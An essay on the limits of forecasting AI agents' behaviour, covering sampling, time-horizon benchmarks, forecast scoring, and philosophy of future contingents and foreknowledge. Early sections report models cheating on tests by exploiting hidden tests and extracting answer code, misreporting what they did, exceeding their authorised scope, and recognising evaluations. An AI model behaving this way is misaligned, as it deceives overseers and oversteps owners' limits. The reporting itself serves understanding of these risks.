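# Limits on predicting the future behaviour of capable AI agents

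## What it means to predict an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. A language model is a program that computes which text is likely to follow a given text, so on its own it can only produce words. In an agent, a second, much simpler program, which developers call the scaffold or harness, finds commands in the model's output, such as opening a file, running a test or searching the web. It executes them and adds the results to the text. The model then continues from the longer text, and the loop repeats until the model produces a closing message or somebody stops it. A run is one execution of this loop on one task, from instruction to final state.

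Chance normally enters at every step. The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

and the software draws one token at random with these probabilities. T is the temperature, a setting that the developer or the user chooses. Suppose only two continuations are in play, "keep" with a score of 2 and "delete" with a score of 0. At T = 1 "keep" has a probability of 88%. At T = 0.5 it has 98%, and as T approaches zero the probability approaches 100% and the draw stops mattering. Developers usually leave some randomness in, because text that always follows the highest score tends to repeat itself, and because a second attempt is worth little if it has to copy the first. So even a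 person with complete access to the model can usually answer the question "what will it do next?" only with a list of probabilities.

### Why people need such forecasts now

A person can read a chatbot's answer before it has any effect, but an agent's commands take effect while it works, and the person who instructed it may not check the result until many hours later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that agents can complete. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long human experts need, at which an agent succeeds half the time. The leading models at the time, such as OpenAI's o3, had time horizons of around 110 minutes. In May 2026, the running chart in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* showed an early version of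 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considered any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it then had.

In June, METR (2026) began to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and counted the model's cheating. In one task the model had packed exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests, and in another it had extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measure of the model's ability therefore depended on whether it would do the task or get round it. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's revised plot, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026),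 some abilities are still growing exponentially, but METR's staff judged that none of the new AI evaluations designed by models were useful.

Figures from real work are lower. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's agents complete 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, up from 23% in March. The rate varies widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve the models. METR and OpenAI used different tasks and models, so their figures do not strictly contradict each other. But a manager who used a benchmark success rate to predict how well agents would do in her own office would probably be wrong by a wide margin.

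In September 2026 OpenAI had to act on a forecast of a model's behaviour. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but said on 28 September that it would not. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had shown more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than its predecessor. It sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become better at finishing complex tasks. Jain described the balance between the two as difficult, because developers want an agent to push through obstacles and also to stop at limits.

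OpenAI had to judge from tests how the model would behave in public use. Because the model never reached the public, nobody will find out how good that judgement was. This often happens with forecasts of harm, because acting on a forecast removes the evidence that would have confirmed or refuted it.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), this was nearly two months after the company scrapped the earlier update to establish stronger safeguards. OpenAI had also briefly paused training of its most capable systems and had only recently resumed, after cutting off the models' internet access. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes passages from OpenAI's system card, the document in which a developer usually publishes test results for a new model. In those passages,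 OpenAI reports that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on the market, on most alignment evaluations, but was more likely to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. thezvi concludes that the new model may have regressed despite its similar scores. This is an inference, but the worry behind it is sound, because the rates testers observe in a model that knows it is being tested strictly apply only to tests.

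The subject here is what an existing agent will do, given its tools and instructions. Forecasting when some ability will exist is a different activity that relies on different evidence. It involves extending a trend across models that nobody has built yet, and the usual dispute is over the trend. For instance, Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that people who extrapolate METR's horizons greatly overestimate the length of real research task that agents can manage. Knowing what an agent can do lets us rule out everything else, but it is much less useful for predicting which of the things it can do it will do.

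In 2023, before agents were common, Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed a research field called *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*. They wanted people to be able to anticipate an AI system's performance and safety in a particular use, and they argued that developers should prioritise this predictability over performance. Their predictors included humans and other AI systems. The choice of predictor matters because one observer may be able to predict an agent that another cannot.

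### Four kinds of forecast

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to tidy a repository, the folder that holds a software project and the record of its changes. One file looks like clutter because no other file refers to it. But it holds settings that the company needs once a year, and the project's notes list it as protected. Will the agent delete the file? People who ask this may want any of four things.

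| Kind of forecast | In the repository | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Action forecast: the particular thing the agent will do at a particular point | "Its next command will delete the protected file." | Any other next command |
| Outcome forecast: the result the agent will reach, by whatever steps | "When the run ends, the protected file will be gone." | The file is there at the end |
| Rate forecast: how often a kind of behaviour will occur over many runs | "It will delete the file in about 20 runs out of 100." | A clearly different share over many runs |
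| Exclusion forecast: a thing the agent will not do | "It will not delete the protected file." | A single deletion |

An agent can delete the file with a command that names it, one that removes a whole directory, or one that removes everything the code does not use. An outcome forecast is right in all three cases, while an action forecast is right in at most one. An agent might also delete the file, fail a test and restore it. The exclusion forecast would then be wrong, even though the repository looks untouched at the end.

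People confuse rate forecasts with exclusion forecasts more often than any other pair. When testers report that a model oversteps its authority in a small share of test runs, they have grounds for a rate forecast. The owner of the repository would like an exclusion forecast, which says that the model will never overstep. Clean runs alone cannot establish that, however many there are, and one bad run refutes it without refuting the rate forecast.

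### How to score a forecast

If a forecaster gives a 20% probability that an agent will delete a file, and the agent deletes it, her forecast was neither right nor wrong. Evaluating her requires looking at many forecasts together. She is calibrated if about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% probability happen, and likewise for every other probability.

A good forecast needs more than calibration. The usual measure of forecasts is the Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25.

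Suppose the agent tidies the repository 100 times and deletes the protected file in 20 of those runs. Before each run, three people forecast what the agent would do.

- Anna gave 20% every time. Her score is (20 × 0.8² + 80 × 0.2²) / 100 = 0.16.
- Ben knew that in 20 long runs the project's notes would drop out of the text that the model receives. He gave 80% for these, and the agent deleted the file in 16 of them. For the other 80 runs he gave 5%, and there it deleted the file in 4. His score is 0.07.
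- Carl was sure that the agent would never do such a thing and gave 0% throughout. His score is 0.20.

Anna and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but Ben's forecasts are worth far more to the owner, who can now stop the long runs. The score also rewards honesty. If the true probability is q and a forecaster states p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used a set of such rules to check METR's horizons, which are forecasts too: they rest on an estimated probability of success for every length of task. With 26 AI systems and 228 tasks, he found that estimates improve if one drops the assumption that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes it hardly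 rises at all. A step from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the length by ten.

For very rare events, the Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of 0% from the correct probability. If an agent deletes the file once in 10,000 runs, Carl's forecast of 0% scores only 0.00000001 worse, on average, than the exact probability would.

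### Where the uncertainty comes from

The term q(1 − q) in the formula is the part of the score that a forecaster cannot reduce by choosing a better p. For Anna, who knew only the general rate, it was 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, her whole score. Ben knew something about the runs that she did not, and his result shows that more than half of her score came from missing information rather than the agent's randomness. His score might shrink further if he read the notes, the instructions and the other files.

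Chance is the uncertainty that would remain for someone who had read everything and knew the exact probabilities at each step, but not which tokens would be drawn. One different token can lead to a different command and then to a different result, so runs of the same agent on the same task vary. For a single run, only lowering the temperature reduces this uncertainty. Chance matters far less over many runs, so a forecaster can predict well how often an agent will take an action even when they can't predict well whether it will do so in a particular run.

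The third source of uncertainty is computation that nobody has done yet. A forecaster could have the model, the instruction and a complete copy of the repository, with the temperature set to zero and the hardware and software fixed. This would eliminate randomness and hidden facts, but she still wouldn't know whether the file will survive, because nobody has worked it out. Philosophers and computer scientists call this logical uncertainty. For example, the factors of 2^67 − 1 were always determined, but people could only guess at them until Frank Nelson Cole published them in 1903. The forecaster could run the agent on the copy and watch, which works as long as the copy matches the original and she has the time. But she would then learn the answer by letting the agent act, if only in a sandbox.

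The boundary between these sources depends on what the observer knows. Most software computes its random numbers from a starting value called the seed. A user without the seed has to treat the numbers as chance, but an engineer who has it is uncertain about them only because she hasn't run the computation.

### Determinism, predictability and fixing the outcome

Determinism, predictability and fixing an outcome are easily confused. Determinism is the thesis that the present state of the world and the laws of nature together allow only one future. A system is predictable to a given predictor if the predictor has enough information, time and memory to say reliably, in advance, what the system will do. To fix an outcome is to make every other outcome impossible.

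Determinism, predictability and a guaranteed outcome are distinct, and the repository example shows each without the others. At temperature zero the agent is deterministic for practical purposes, but a forecaster who lacks the time to run it cannot predict what it will do. Pierre-Simon Laplace's imagined intellect, which calculates the whole future from the present, could predict it because it has unlimited time. An agent that draws its tokens at random but keeps the file in 999 runs out of 1,000 is highly predictable on whether it will keep the file, whether or not determinism is true. An owner who puts the file on a disk that the agent cannot write to has guaranteed that the file survives, without being able to predict any of the agent's commands. Ben, who gave the file a 95% chance of surviving in the short runs, was right about most of them but had not guaranteed the outcome of any.

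## The sea battle: is a true statement about tomorrow already unavoidable?

Some philosophers have argued that nobody can be right about the future in the modest way that Ben was. Suppose he says at noon that the file will survive. They reasoned that if his statement is already true, it is too late for anything to destroy the file. The argument is at least as old as Aristotle, whose example was a sea battle. Its conclusion is logical fatalism, which Massie's *Diodorus Cronus and the Logic of Time* defines as the claim that logic alone can show that necessity governs the course of events. Because the argument doesn't rely on laws of nature, if it worked, it would apply equally to an agent that draws its tokens at random and to one at temperature zero.

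### Aristotle's argument

The dispute is about future contingents, which are statements about a future event that may happen or not happen. Aristotle, in *De Interpretatione 9*, sets out the fatalist's reasoning in order to reject it. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Today one person says that there will be a sea battle tomorrow, and another says that there will not.
2. Every statement is either true or false, so one of the two is already speaking the truth.
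3. If it is true today that there will be a battle, the battle cannot fail to happen.
4. If it is true today that there will be no battle, the battle cannot happen.
5. So the battle is already either unavoidable or impossible.
6. It makes no difference when anyone spoke, or whether anyone did. A person could have made either statement ten thousand years ago. So nobody could ever have prevented anything that happens.

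Aristotle thought it absurd that whatever will happen is already unavoidable, because deliberation would then be pointless, and we can see that many events result from deliberation and action. A cloak that will in fact wear out, for example, could still be cut up first. He did accept that a thing cannot fail to happen while it is happening, but a battle under way at noon may still have been easy to prevent that morning.

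Step 2 relies on bivalence, the principle that every statement is either true or false. Excluded middle is the related principle that "P or not P" always holds. Aristotle kept excluded middle. He held that there must either be a battle tomorrow or not be one, though neither outcome is necessary on its own. Many readers think he gave up bivalence for future contingents. Others think he kept it and objected to the move from truth to necessity in steps 3 and 4.

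### The misplaced "necessarily"

That move looks like a slip over what the word "necessarily" applies to, which logicians call its scope. Compare two sentences, where T stands for "it is true that P" and the box for "necessarily":

- Necessarily, if it is true that P, then P. □(T → P)
- If it is true that P, then necessarily P. T → □P

Let P be "there will be a battle tomorrow" and T be "it is true today that there will be a battle tomorrow". Necessarily, if T holds, P holds, but it does not follow that if T holds, P is necessary. Suppose two tomorrows are possible, one with a battle and one without. T and P both hold in the first and both fail in the second, so T never holds without P. But even when T holds, P is not necessary, because the peaceful tomorrow was also possible. Similarly, it is necessary that if a log accurately records that an agent deleted a file, the agent deleted it, but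 this does not mean the agent had to delete it.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foreknowledge and Free Will*, the problem disappears once we correct this mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* is rightly more cautious, and suggests that the argument probably relies instead on a theory of truth in which a statement is true today only if something in today's world makes it true. Nobody can now change how today's world is, so under that theory steps 3 and 4 are no longer a mistake.

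But the assumption is doubtful. Suppose somebody said in 1972 that the racehorse Red Rum would win the Grand National the following year. Red Rum did win, and we would ordinarily say that the speaker was right in 1972, without supposing that anything in 1972 had made the win inevitable. Red Rum's win in 1973 seems to be enough to make the statement true.

### The fixed past

Diodorus Cronus, who taught in Athens in the generation after Aristotle, approached fatalism through the past. His reasoning is known as the master argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Diodorus Cronus* explains, the main report of it comes from the Stoic Epictetus, who lists three propositions that cannot all be true:

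- Every truth about the past is necessary.
- Nothing impossible follows from something possible.
- Something is possible that neither is true nor ever will be.

Diodorus accepted both the necessity of the past and the rule that nothing impossible follows from the possible. He concluded that only what is true or will be true is possible. The Stoic Chrysippus rejected the rule instead. The followers of his predecessor Cleanthes rejected the necessity of the past, according to the translation of Epictetus in The Information Philosopher's *Master Argument of Diodorus Cronus*.

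Epictetus does not report how Diodorus got from his premises to his conclusion, and Massie thinks the missing reasoning probably never existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a tentative reconstruction. If a man who did not train in gymnastics as a child were to become an Olympic gymnast, it would follow that he had trained as a child, which is now impossible. Nothing impossible follows from something possible, so he cannot become an Olympic gymnast.

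The same argument applies to a file that the agent will in fact keep. Yesterday it was true that the agent would keep the file. That is a truth about the past, so it is necessary. If the agent deleted the file, it would not have been true yesterday that the agent would keep it, which is impossible. So the agent cannot delete the file. Diodorus accepted such results. He held that a child can become a grammarian only if he one day does. On this view, people who test agents would lose the useful distinction between an agent that is unable to delete a protected file and one that happens never to do so.

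Todd and Fischer, in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on fatalism, state what they consider the best argument of this kind. They use the purchase of a book, but the file will do:

1. Nobody has any choice about the fact that, a thousand years ago, it was true that the agent would delete the file today.
2. Necessarily, if that was true a thousand years ago, the agent deletes the file today.
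3. So nobody has any choice about whether the agent deletes the file today.

This argument correctly applies "necessarily" to the whole conditional, so it avoids the scope mistake. Its conclusion relies on a further principle, that nobody has a choice about what necessarily follows from something nobody has a choice about. If □ means "it is now unavoidable that", the principle has the form of a standard rule of modal logic: from □(P → Q) and □P, infer □Q. Few philosophers reject the principle, so most of the debate is about the claim that nobody has a choice about the past truth.

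The classic reply comes from William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century logician who wanted to reconcile human freedom with God's foreknowledge. Ockham observed that some statements are worded as if they were about one time but are actually about another. "Yesterday the agent wrote in its plan that it would delete the file" is about yesterday, and nothing can change it now. "Yesterday it was true that the agent would delete the file" is partly about today. Philosophers now call the first a hard fact about the past and the second a soft fact. Only hard facts are fixed, and the past truth that the argument relies on is a soft fact. The gymnast's case is much more convincing than the file's because his lack of childhood training is a hard fact.

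Todd and Fischer agree that a reply must show that the past truth depends on what happens now, but they warn that not every kind of dependence is enough. Suppose Jones sits in chains. If he had stood up, he may not have been in chains just before, but this gives him no choice about the chains. They think Ockham's account comes closest to the right kind of dependence, of those they compare. Critics answer that if the statement was true a thousand years ago, some hard fact must have made it true then. Aristotle's fatalist needed this theory of truth. Anyone who accepts it and still wants an open future has to deny that the statement was true in advance.

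### Four answers on one tree

Arthur Prior, the logician who founded the modern logic of tense, studied these options with a diagram that Saul Kripke had suggested to him in a 1958 letter. In the diagram for the file, a line runs from left to right through the morning and forks at noon, when the model is about to draw the token that decides its next command. The agent deletes the file a minute later on the upper branch and keeps it on the lower one. There is only one line to the left of the fork because the past does not branch. A history is a complete path from the far left to the end of one branch, so the two histories share everything up to noon.

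The fork stands for two continuations that are really possible, not just two that an observer without the seed cannot rule out. Suppose both are open at noon, when somebody says, "The agent will delete the file." The table shows how four readings classify this statement and two related ones. The Ockhamist row is for the case in which the agent goes on to delete the file.

| Reading | "It will delete the file" | "It will keep the file" | "It will delete the file or it will keep it" |
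|---|---|---|---|
| Łukasiewicz | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Peircean | False | False | False |
| Ockhamist | True | False | True |
| Thomason | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false | True |

In the 1920s and 1930s, the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz added a third truth value, "undetermined", because nothing today makes the statement true or false. In his system, the value of an "or" sentence depends only on the values of its parts, and two undetermined parts give an undetermined whole. "The agent will delete the file or keep it" is therefore undetermined rather than true, although those are the only two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* recounts how Prior showed that changing the rules for "or" would not help. "It will delete or it will not delete" should be true, and "it will delete or it will delete" should be undetermined.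 But both sentences join two undetermined parts, so any rule that uses only the values of the parts has to give them the same value.

Prior favoured a reading named after the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, which counts a statement about the future as true only if the event happens on every branch. While both outcomes remain possible, "it will delete the file" and "it will keep the file" are both false. This leaves every statement either true or false and removes the fatalist's starting point, but only because "will" now means "will inevitably". On this reading, the man who backed Red Rum in 1972 said something false. Even after the agent has deleted the file, we cannot truly say that at noon it was going to. *Branching Time* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025) reports that most logicians now consider the reading inadequate, though Todd defends it and considers the result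 about the deleted file an advantage.

Engineers nevertheless use the Peircean system's counterpart in computer science, a formal language called CTL (computation tree logic), to check programs. When the owner of the repository asks for a guarantee, she wants a claim of this kind, that the agent does not delete the file on any branch. The write-protected disk would make the claim true by removing the upper branch, but a correct forecast does not remove any branches.

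On the Ockhamist reading, the statement is true if the agent deletes the file on the branch that events will actually follow. This fits ordinary speech and keeps classical logic. It also answers the fatalist, since the statement can be true at noon while the other branch is still possible. But this reading assumes that one branch is the actual one. Prior's own Ockhamist system did not assume this. It defined truth relative to a given history and left open which history counts. Adding an actual branch raises the question of what, at noon, makes that branch the actual one. Richmond Thomason thought that a world with an open future has no such branch. Defenders can reply that the branch is special only in being the one that will happen, and that we must wait to find out which it is. That reply seems enough for forecasting, though it will not satisfy anyone who wants something in the present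 to make the statement true.

Thomason's alternative, supervaluationism, keeps the tree but marks no branch as the actual future. A statement is true if it holds on every history that passes through the present moment, false if it fails on every one, and otherwise neither. "It will delete the file or it will keep it" holds on both histories, so it is true even though neither half is true by itself, which many people find odd. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* raises an objection I think is weightier, about a man called Bob who has bet on a horse.

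Halfway through the race, a friend tells Bob that the horse will win, and Bob says he hopes that's true. He is hoping that the horse will win, not that its victory is already inevitable. If it wins, he will tell his friend "You were right", but on Thomason's reading the friend's remark wasn't true when he made it. John MacFarlane tries to repair this by making truth also depend on when someone assesses the statement. The friend's remark is then neither true nor false if assessed during the race, but true if assessed after the horse has won.

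Łukasiewicz, Prior and Thomason all reject the argument from the fixed past by denying that an open statement about today was true a thousand years ago. But if no such statement is true in advance, as all three hold, it is hard to see why anyone is entitled to assert one. Their view also implies that nobody could know that the agent will delete the file, even when deletion is overwhelmingly likely, because nobody can know what is not true.

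### What a forecast of 70% asserts

Instead of asserting that the agent will delete the file, a forecaster can give the deletion a probability of 70%. The obvious interpretation is that the statement "it will delete the file" has a 70% chance of being true. This is correct on the Ockhamist reading, because 70% is the probability that the agent deletes the file in the actual branch.

On the other three readings, the 0.7 forecast cannot be correct. While both branches are open, neither "it will delete the file" nor "it will keep the file" is true yet, so the probability that either is already true is zero. Thomason's reading gives the "or" sentence a probability of 1 of being true and each half a probability of 0, although the probability that one of two mutually exclusive outcomes happens should be the sum of their probabilities. We also can't treat 0.7 as a truth value between false and true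 if the values of the parts are to fix the value of the whole. Prior's objection applies again, because at odds of 50% "delete or keep" needs the value 1 and "delete or delete" needs the value 0.5, even though the parts of both sentences have the value 0.5.

The solution is to attach the probability to the branches. If we replace the single fork with ten equally likely branches, and the agent deletes the file on seven of them, the forecast means that branches with a deletion carry 70% of the total weight. This is compatible with all four readings because it leaves open whether one of the ten is already the actual branch. Aristotle left room for a similar view of things that usually happen but may not, when he wrote that one of two opposites may be "true rather than the other, yet not already true or false".

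Wherever the weights come from, 70% leaves three branches on which the file survives.

A minute after noon, the dispute no longer affects the forecast's score. Suppose the agent has deleted the file. "The agent deleted the file" is now a statement about the past, and every history that runs through the present moment contains the deletion, so the statement is true on all four readings. The scorer records a 1, and the forecast of 70% gets a Brier score of (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the agent has kept the file, the scorer records a 0 and the Brier score is 0.49. The readings still disagree about the statement made at noon. If the agent deleted the file, that statement was true for the Ockhamist, false for Prior, and neither for Łukasiewicz and Thomason.

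It would affect the scoring if the forecaster had answered a badly worded question, such as whether the statement "the agent will delete the file" is true at noon. A scorer who followed Prior would have to record a 0 every time the outcome had been open at noon, even if the file was later deleted, so the best forecast in those cases would always be 0%. A question that names an event and a time avoids the problem. For example, somebody can check at 12:05 whether the file is missing from the disk.

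## A predictor who is never or almost never wrong

Ockham answered the fatalist by pointing out that "yesterday it was true that the agent would delete the file" is partly about today. His answer is harder to accept if somebody predicted the deletion yesterday, because the prediction involved a belief, which is now part of the past in a way that the mere truth of the statement need not be. If the believer cannot be wrong, the deletion seems to be as settled as the belief.

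Theological fatalism is the view that if a God who cannot be mistaken knows in advance what a person will do, the person has to do it and so does not do it freely. This is a problem for anyone who believes that God knows the whole future and that people choose freely. It also matters to people who believe neither, because the argument for it is the strongest anyone has made that a good enough forecast leaves a person unable to do anything else.

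### The telephone at nine

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Foreknowledge and Free Will* gives a version of the argument that goes back to a 1965 paper by Nelson Pike. Suppose your telephone will ring at 9 tomorrow morning, and let T be the statement that you will answer it. Something is "now-necessary" if nobody can do anything about it any more, like milk already spilled. God believes a thing infallibly if God cannot believe it and be wrong.

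1. Yesterday God infallibly believed T.
2. If something happened in the past, it is now-necessary that it happened.
3. So it is now-necessary that God believed T yesterday.
4. Necessarily, if God believed T yesterday, then T.
5. If p is now-necessary, and necessarily q holds if p does, then q is now-necessary.
6. So T is now-necessary.
7. If T is now-necessary, you cannot do otherwise than answer the telephone.
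8. So you cannot do otherwise than answer it.
9. If you cannot do otherwise when you act, you do not act freely.
10. So you will not answer the telephone freely.

Philosophers broadly agree that the conclusion follows from the premises. Like Todd and Fischer's argument about the file, the argument avoids the scope mistake. Steps 4 and 7 are true by definition, so anyone who wants to keep both foreknowledge and freedom has to deny step 1, 2, 5 or 9, and people have denied each of them.

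Boethius, in the sixth century, denied step 1. He held that God is outside time and so did not believe anything *yesterday*. God sees all events at once, which Aquinas later compared to the way the centre of a circle is present to every point on the circumference. Linda Zagzebski objects that we have no more power over a timeless realm than over the past, so the argument can start again from God's timeless knowledge. Peter van Inwagen imagines a timeless God who creates a stone slab inscribed with the prediction that van Inwagen will answer the phone at 9:00 on 27 May 2034. The slab is in time even if God is not. Prior rejected step 1 for a different reason. If no statement about an open future is true yet, God has no such truth to believe.

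Ockham denied step 2 because he thought God's belief about tomorrow is also a soft fact. Alvin Plantinga developed this view by arguing that you may be able to do something which, if you did it, would mean that God had held a different belief. This would not change the past, since there would only ever have been one past. But a belief looks like a genuine past event. John Martin Fischer points out that for the belief to be a soft fact, the same state of God's mind would have to count as the belief that you will answer if you do answer, and as a different belief, or no belief, if you don't.

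More recent defenders of this line argue that God believed you would answer because you are going to answer, and not the other way round. But suppose a bank teller has an alarm that sends its signal back in time, and the police are already on their way because she is about to press the button. It seems she can still leave the button alone only if the alarm has malfunctioned, and an infallible God is never wrong.

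Luis de Molina, a sixteenth-century Jesuit, is most often associated with denying step 5. He taught that God knows what every possible free person would freely do in every possible situation, and that God knows the future by combining this knowledge with the decision about which people and situations to create. But as Fischer has noted, this doctrine doesn't make any premise false. Molina offers an explanation of how God could know that you will answer the telephone, but he doesn't explain how you could let it ring.

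Step 9 is the principle of alternative possibilities, which Harry Frankfurt attacked in 1969. In a typical Frankfurt-style example, a neurosurgeon, Black, wants Jones to kill Smith. He puts a device in Jones's brain that will make her decide to kill Smith if she shows signs of deciding against it. Jones decides to kill Smith on her own, and the device never intervenes. She seems responsible, although she could not have done otherwise. David Hunt, following Augustine, thinks foreknowledge is a case of the same kind, because without God's belief you would still answer the telephone for exactly the same reasons. Critics reply that Jones did have a small alternative, since she could have shown the sign that sets off the device.

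Denying step 9 doesn't help a forecaster who wants to know whether a forecast makes its outcome unavoidable. Someone who denies only step 9 still accepts step 8, that you cannot do otherwise than answer, and adds that you answer freely. To avoid the conclusion in step 8, the forecaster has to find a flaw earlier in the argument.

### Right 99 times in 100

It does fail earlier with any predictor we are likely to meet. Replace God with Dora, who has known you for years and is right about you 99% of the time. Yesterday she believed that you would answer the telephone. Nobody can change that now, so steps 2 and 3 still hold. But step 4 now reads "necessarily, if Dora believed T yesterday, then T", which is false. There is a possible morning on which Dora had believed exactly what she actually believed and you let the telephone ring. All we can put in place of step 4 is a probability:

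P(T | Dora believed T) = 0.99

Step 5 transfers necessity only across a conditional that is itself necessary, so the necessity of Dora's past belief does not transfer to your act, and steps 6 to 10 do not follow. Raising her accuracy to 99.9999% would not help, because step 4 requires that error be impossible. A perfect record would not help either, because a predictor who has never been wrong may still be wrong later.

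Appealing to knowledge restores step 4 but undermines step 2. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a wife who knows today that her husband will choose tea tomorrow. Nobody can know something false, so it is necessary that if she knows it, he will choose tea. But she has a belief based on good evidence, which amounts to knowledge only if he does choose tea. That she *knows* is therefore partly a fact about tomorrow, which makes it a soft fact. The part of her knowledge that is already fixed, her belief, does not guarantee that he will choose tea.

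### Prediction by running a copy

You pick up the telephone because of your habits, and Dora formed her belief by watching those same habits. Her prediction and your act have a common cause, as a falling barometer and a storm do. Her belief does not cause your act, so changing her belief would not stop you from picking up the telephone.

A predictor can be much more exact when the agent is an AI. Suppose an engineer loads a second copy of the agent's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds to a text. She runs the copy on the same kind of hardware and software, with the same instruction, the same random seed and an identical repository. The two models compute the same scores for the next token, and the seed produces the same draw, so they issue the same command. Because the repositories are identical, they also get the same reply. This repeats at every step until the end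 of the run. If she starts the copy an hour before the original and it deletes the protected file at eleven, the original will delete it at noon.

The copy does not cause the deletion. If the engineer had unplugged the copy at half past ten, the original would still have deleted the file at noon. But if she uses what she has learned and makes the disk read-only at half past eleven, the file survives, because the original no longer faces the situation the copy faced. The copy's behaviour was an excellent forecast of what the agent would do in an unprotected repository, and the engineer could still prevent the deletion.

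This agent may really be unable to do otherwise, since its weights, input and seed settle every step, but they would settle it just as firmly if nobody had made a copy. Patrick Todd has argued something similar about God. He says that if foreknowledge shows that an act is unfree, it is probably unfree because of the causal conditions that made it foreseeable. Fischer and Ryan Wasserman answer that a constraint on freedom need not be causal. On either view, the fact that a computed result is unavoidable would give the owner no reason to leave the disk unprotected.

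Predicting an agent's behaviour by running a copy of it takes as much computation as the behaviour itself. If the original needs 300,000 tokens to tidy the repository, the copy must generate the same 300,000 tokens first. A faster machine would deliver the answer earlier, but it would not reduce the computation. The copy also needs a replica of everything the agent deals with, which is easy for a folder of files but close to impossible for a customer who replies to its emails.

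A forecaster can save money by using a less faithful copy. In *Prisoners' Dilemma is a Newcomb Problem*, David Lewis (1979) discusses replicas that stand in for a person making a decision, and allows that one might be just a pattern of bits in a computer. A perfect replica predicts best, but he thought even a poor one may have significant predictive power. So a smaller model or a simplified repository may still support a decent forecast, but the forecaster then has to find out how often it is wrong.

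### Newcomb's problem

Lewis was interested in replicas because of a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already forecast your choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it forecast that you would take both.

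| | It forecast one box | It forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make. If you weigh the outcomes by their probability given your choice, you get

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

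This is the calculation of evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by how good the news would be that you had done it. It favours one box by a huge margin. It also needs very little accuracy. If the predictor is right with probability a, the two options are equally good when

a × 1,000,000 = a × 1,000 + (1 − a) × 1,001,000

which gives a = 0.5005. A predictor who is right 50.05% of the time, barely better than a coin, is enough to make the two options equal. Lewis accordingly regarded the extreme reliability in the usual story as inessential.

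Causal decision theorists take both boxes, because the million is either in the opaque box or not, and nothing you do now can change that. Let m be the probability that it is there. Taking only the opaque box is then worth m × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth m × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever m is.

This reasoning can fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who argues that he should not study because studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail. He overlooks that studying affects whether he passes. In Newcomb's problem, the choice does not affect what is in the boxes, so a causal theorist can ignore the correlation.

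The obvious objection to taking both boxes is that about 99 of every 100 people who take one box leave with $1 million, while about 99 of every 100 who take both leave with $1,000. Causal theorists answer that the predictor has chosen to reward irrationality, and that each of the millionaires passed up another $1,000. Howard Sobel thought this was true even if the predictor is certain to be right. Some causal theorists grant that, before the predictor looks at you, it would be rational to become the kind of person who takes one box.

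The causal reply is harder to defend if the predictor ran a copy of you. The Alignment Forum's *Newcomb's Problem* describes a family of logical decision theories, which recommend deciding as though you were choosing the output of your own decision procedure. Both the prediction and the act depend on that output, so an agent that follows such a theory takes one box. As causal theorists point out, the copy has already finished running and nothing can influence it now, but an agent that takes both boxes also knows that its copy took both. After more than fifty years of argument, the two camps still disagree about whether this knowledge should count as a reason to take one box.

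A forecaster doesn't need to settle the debate over Newcomb's problem, because both sides accept that the predictor will be right 99% of the time and assume that you can still take either one box or two.

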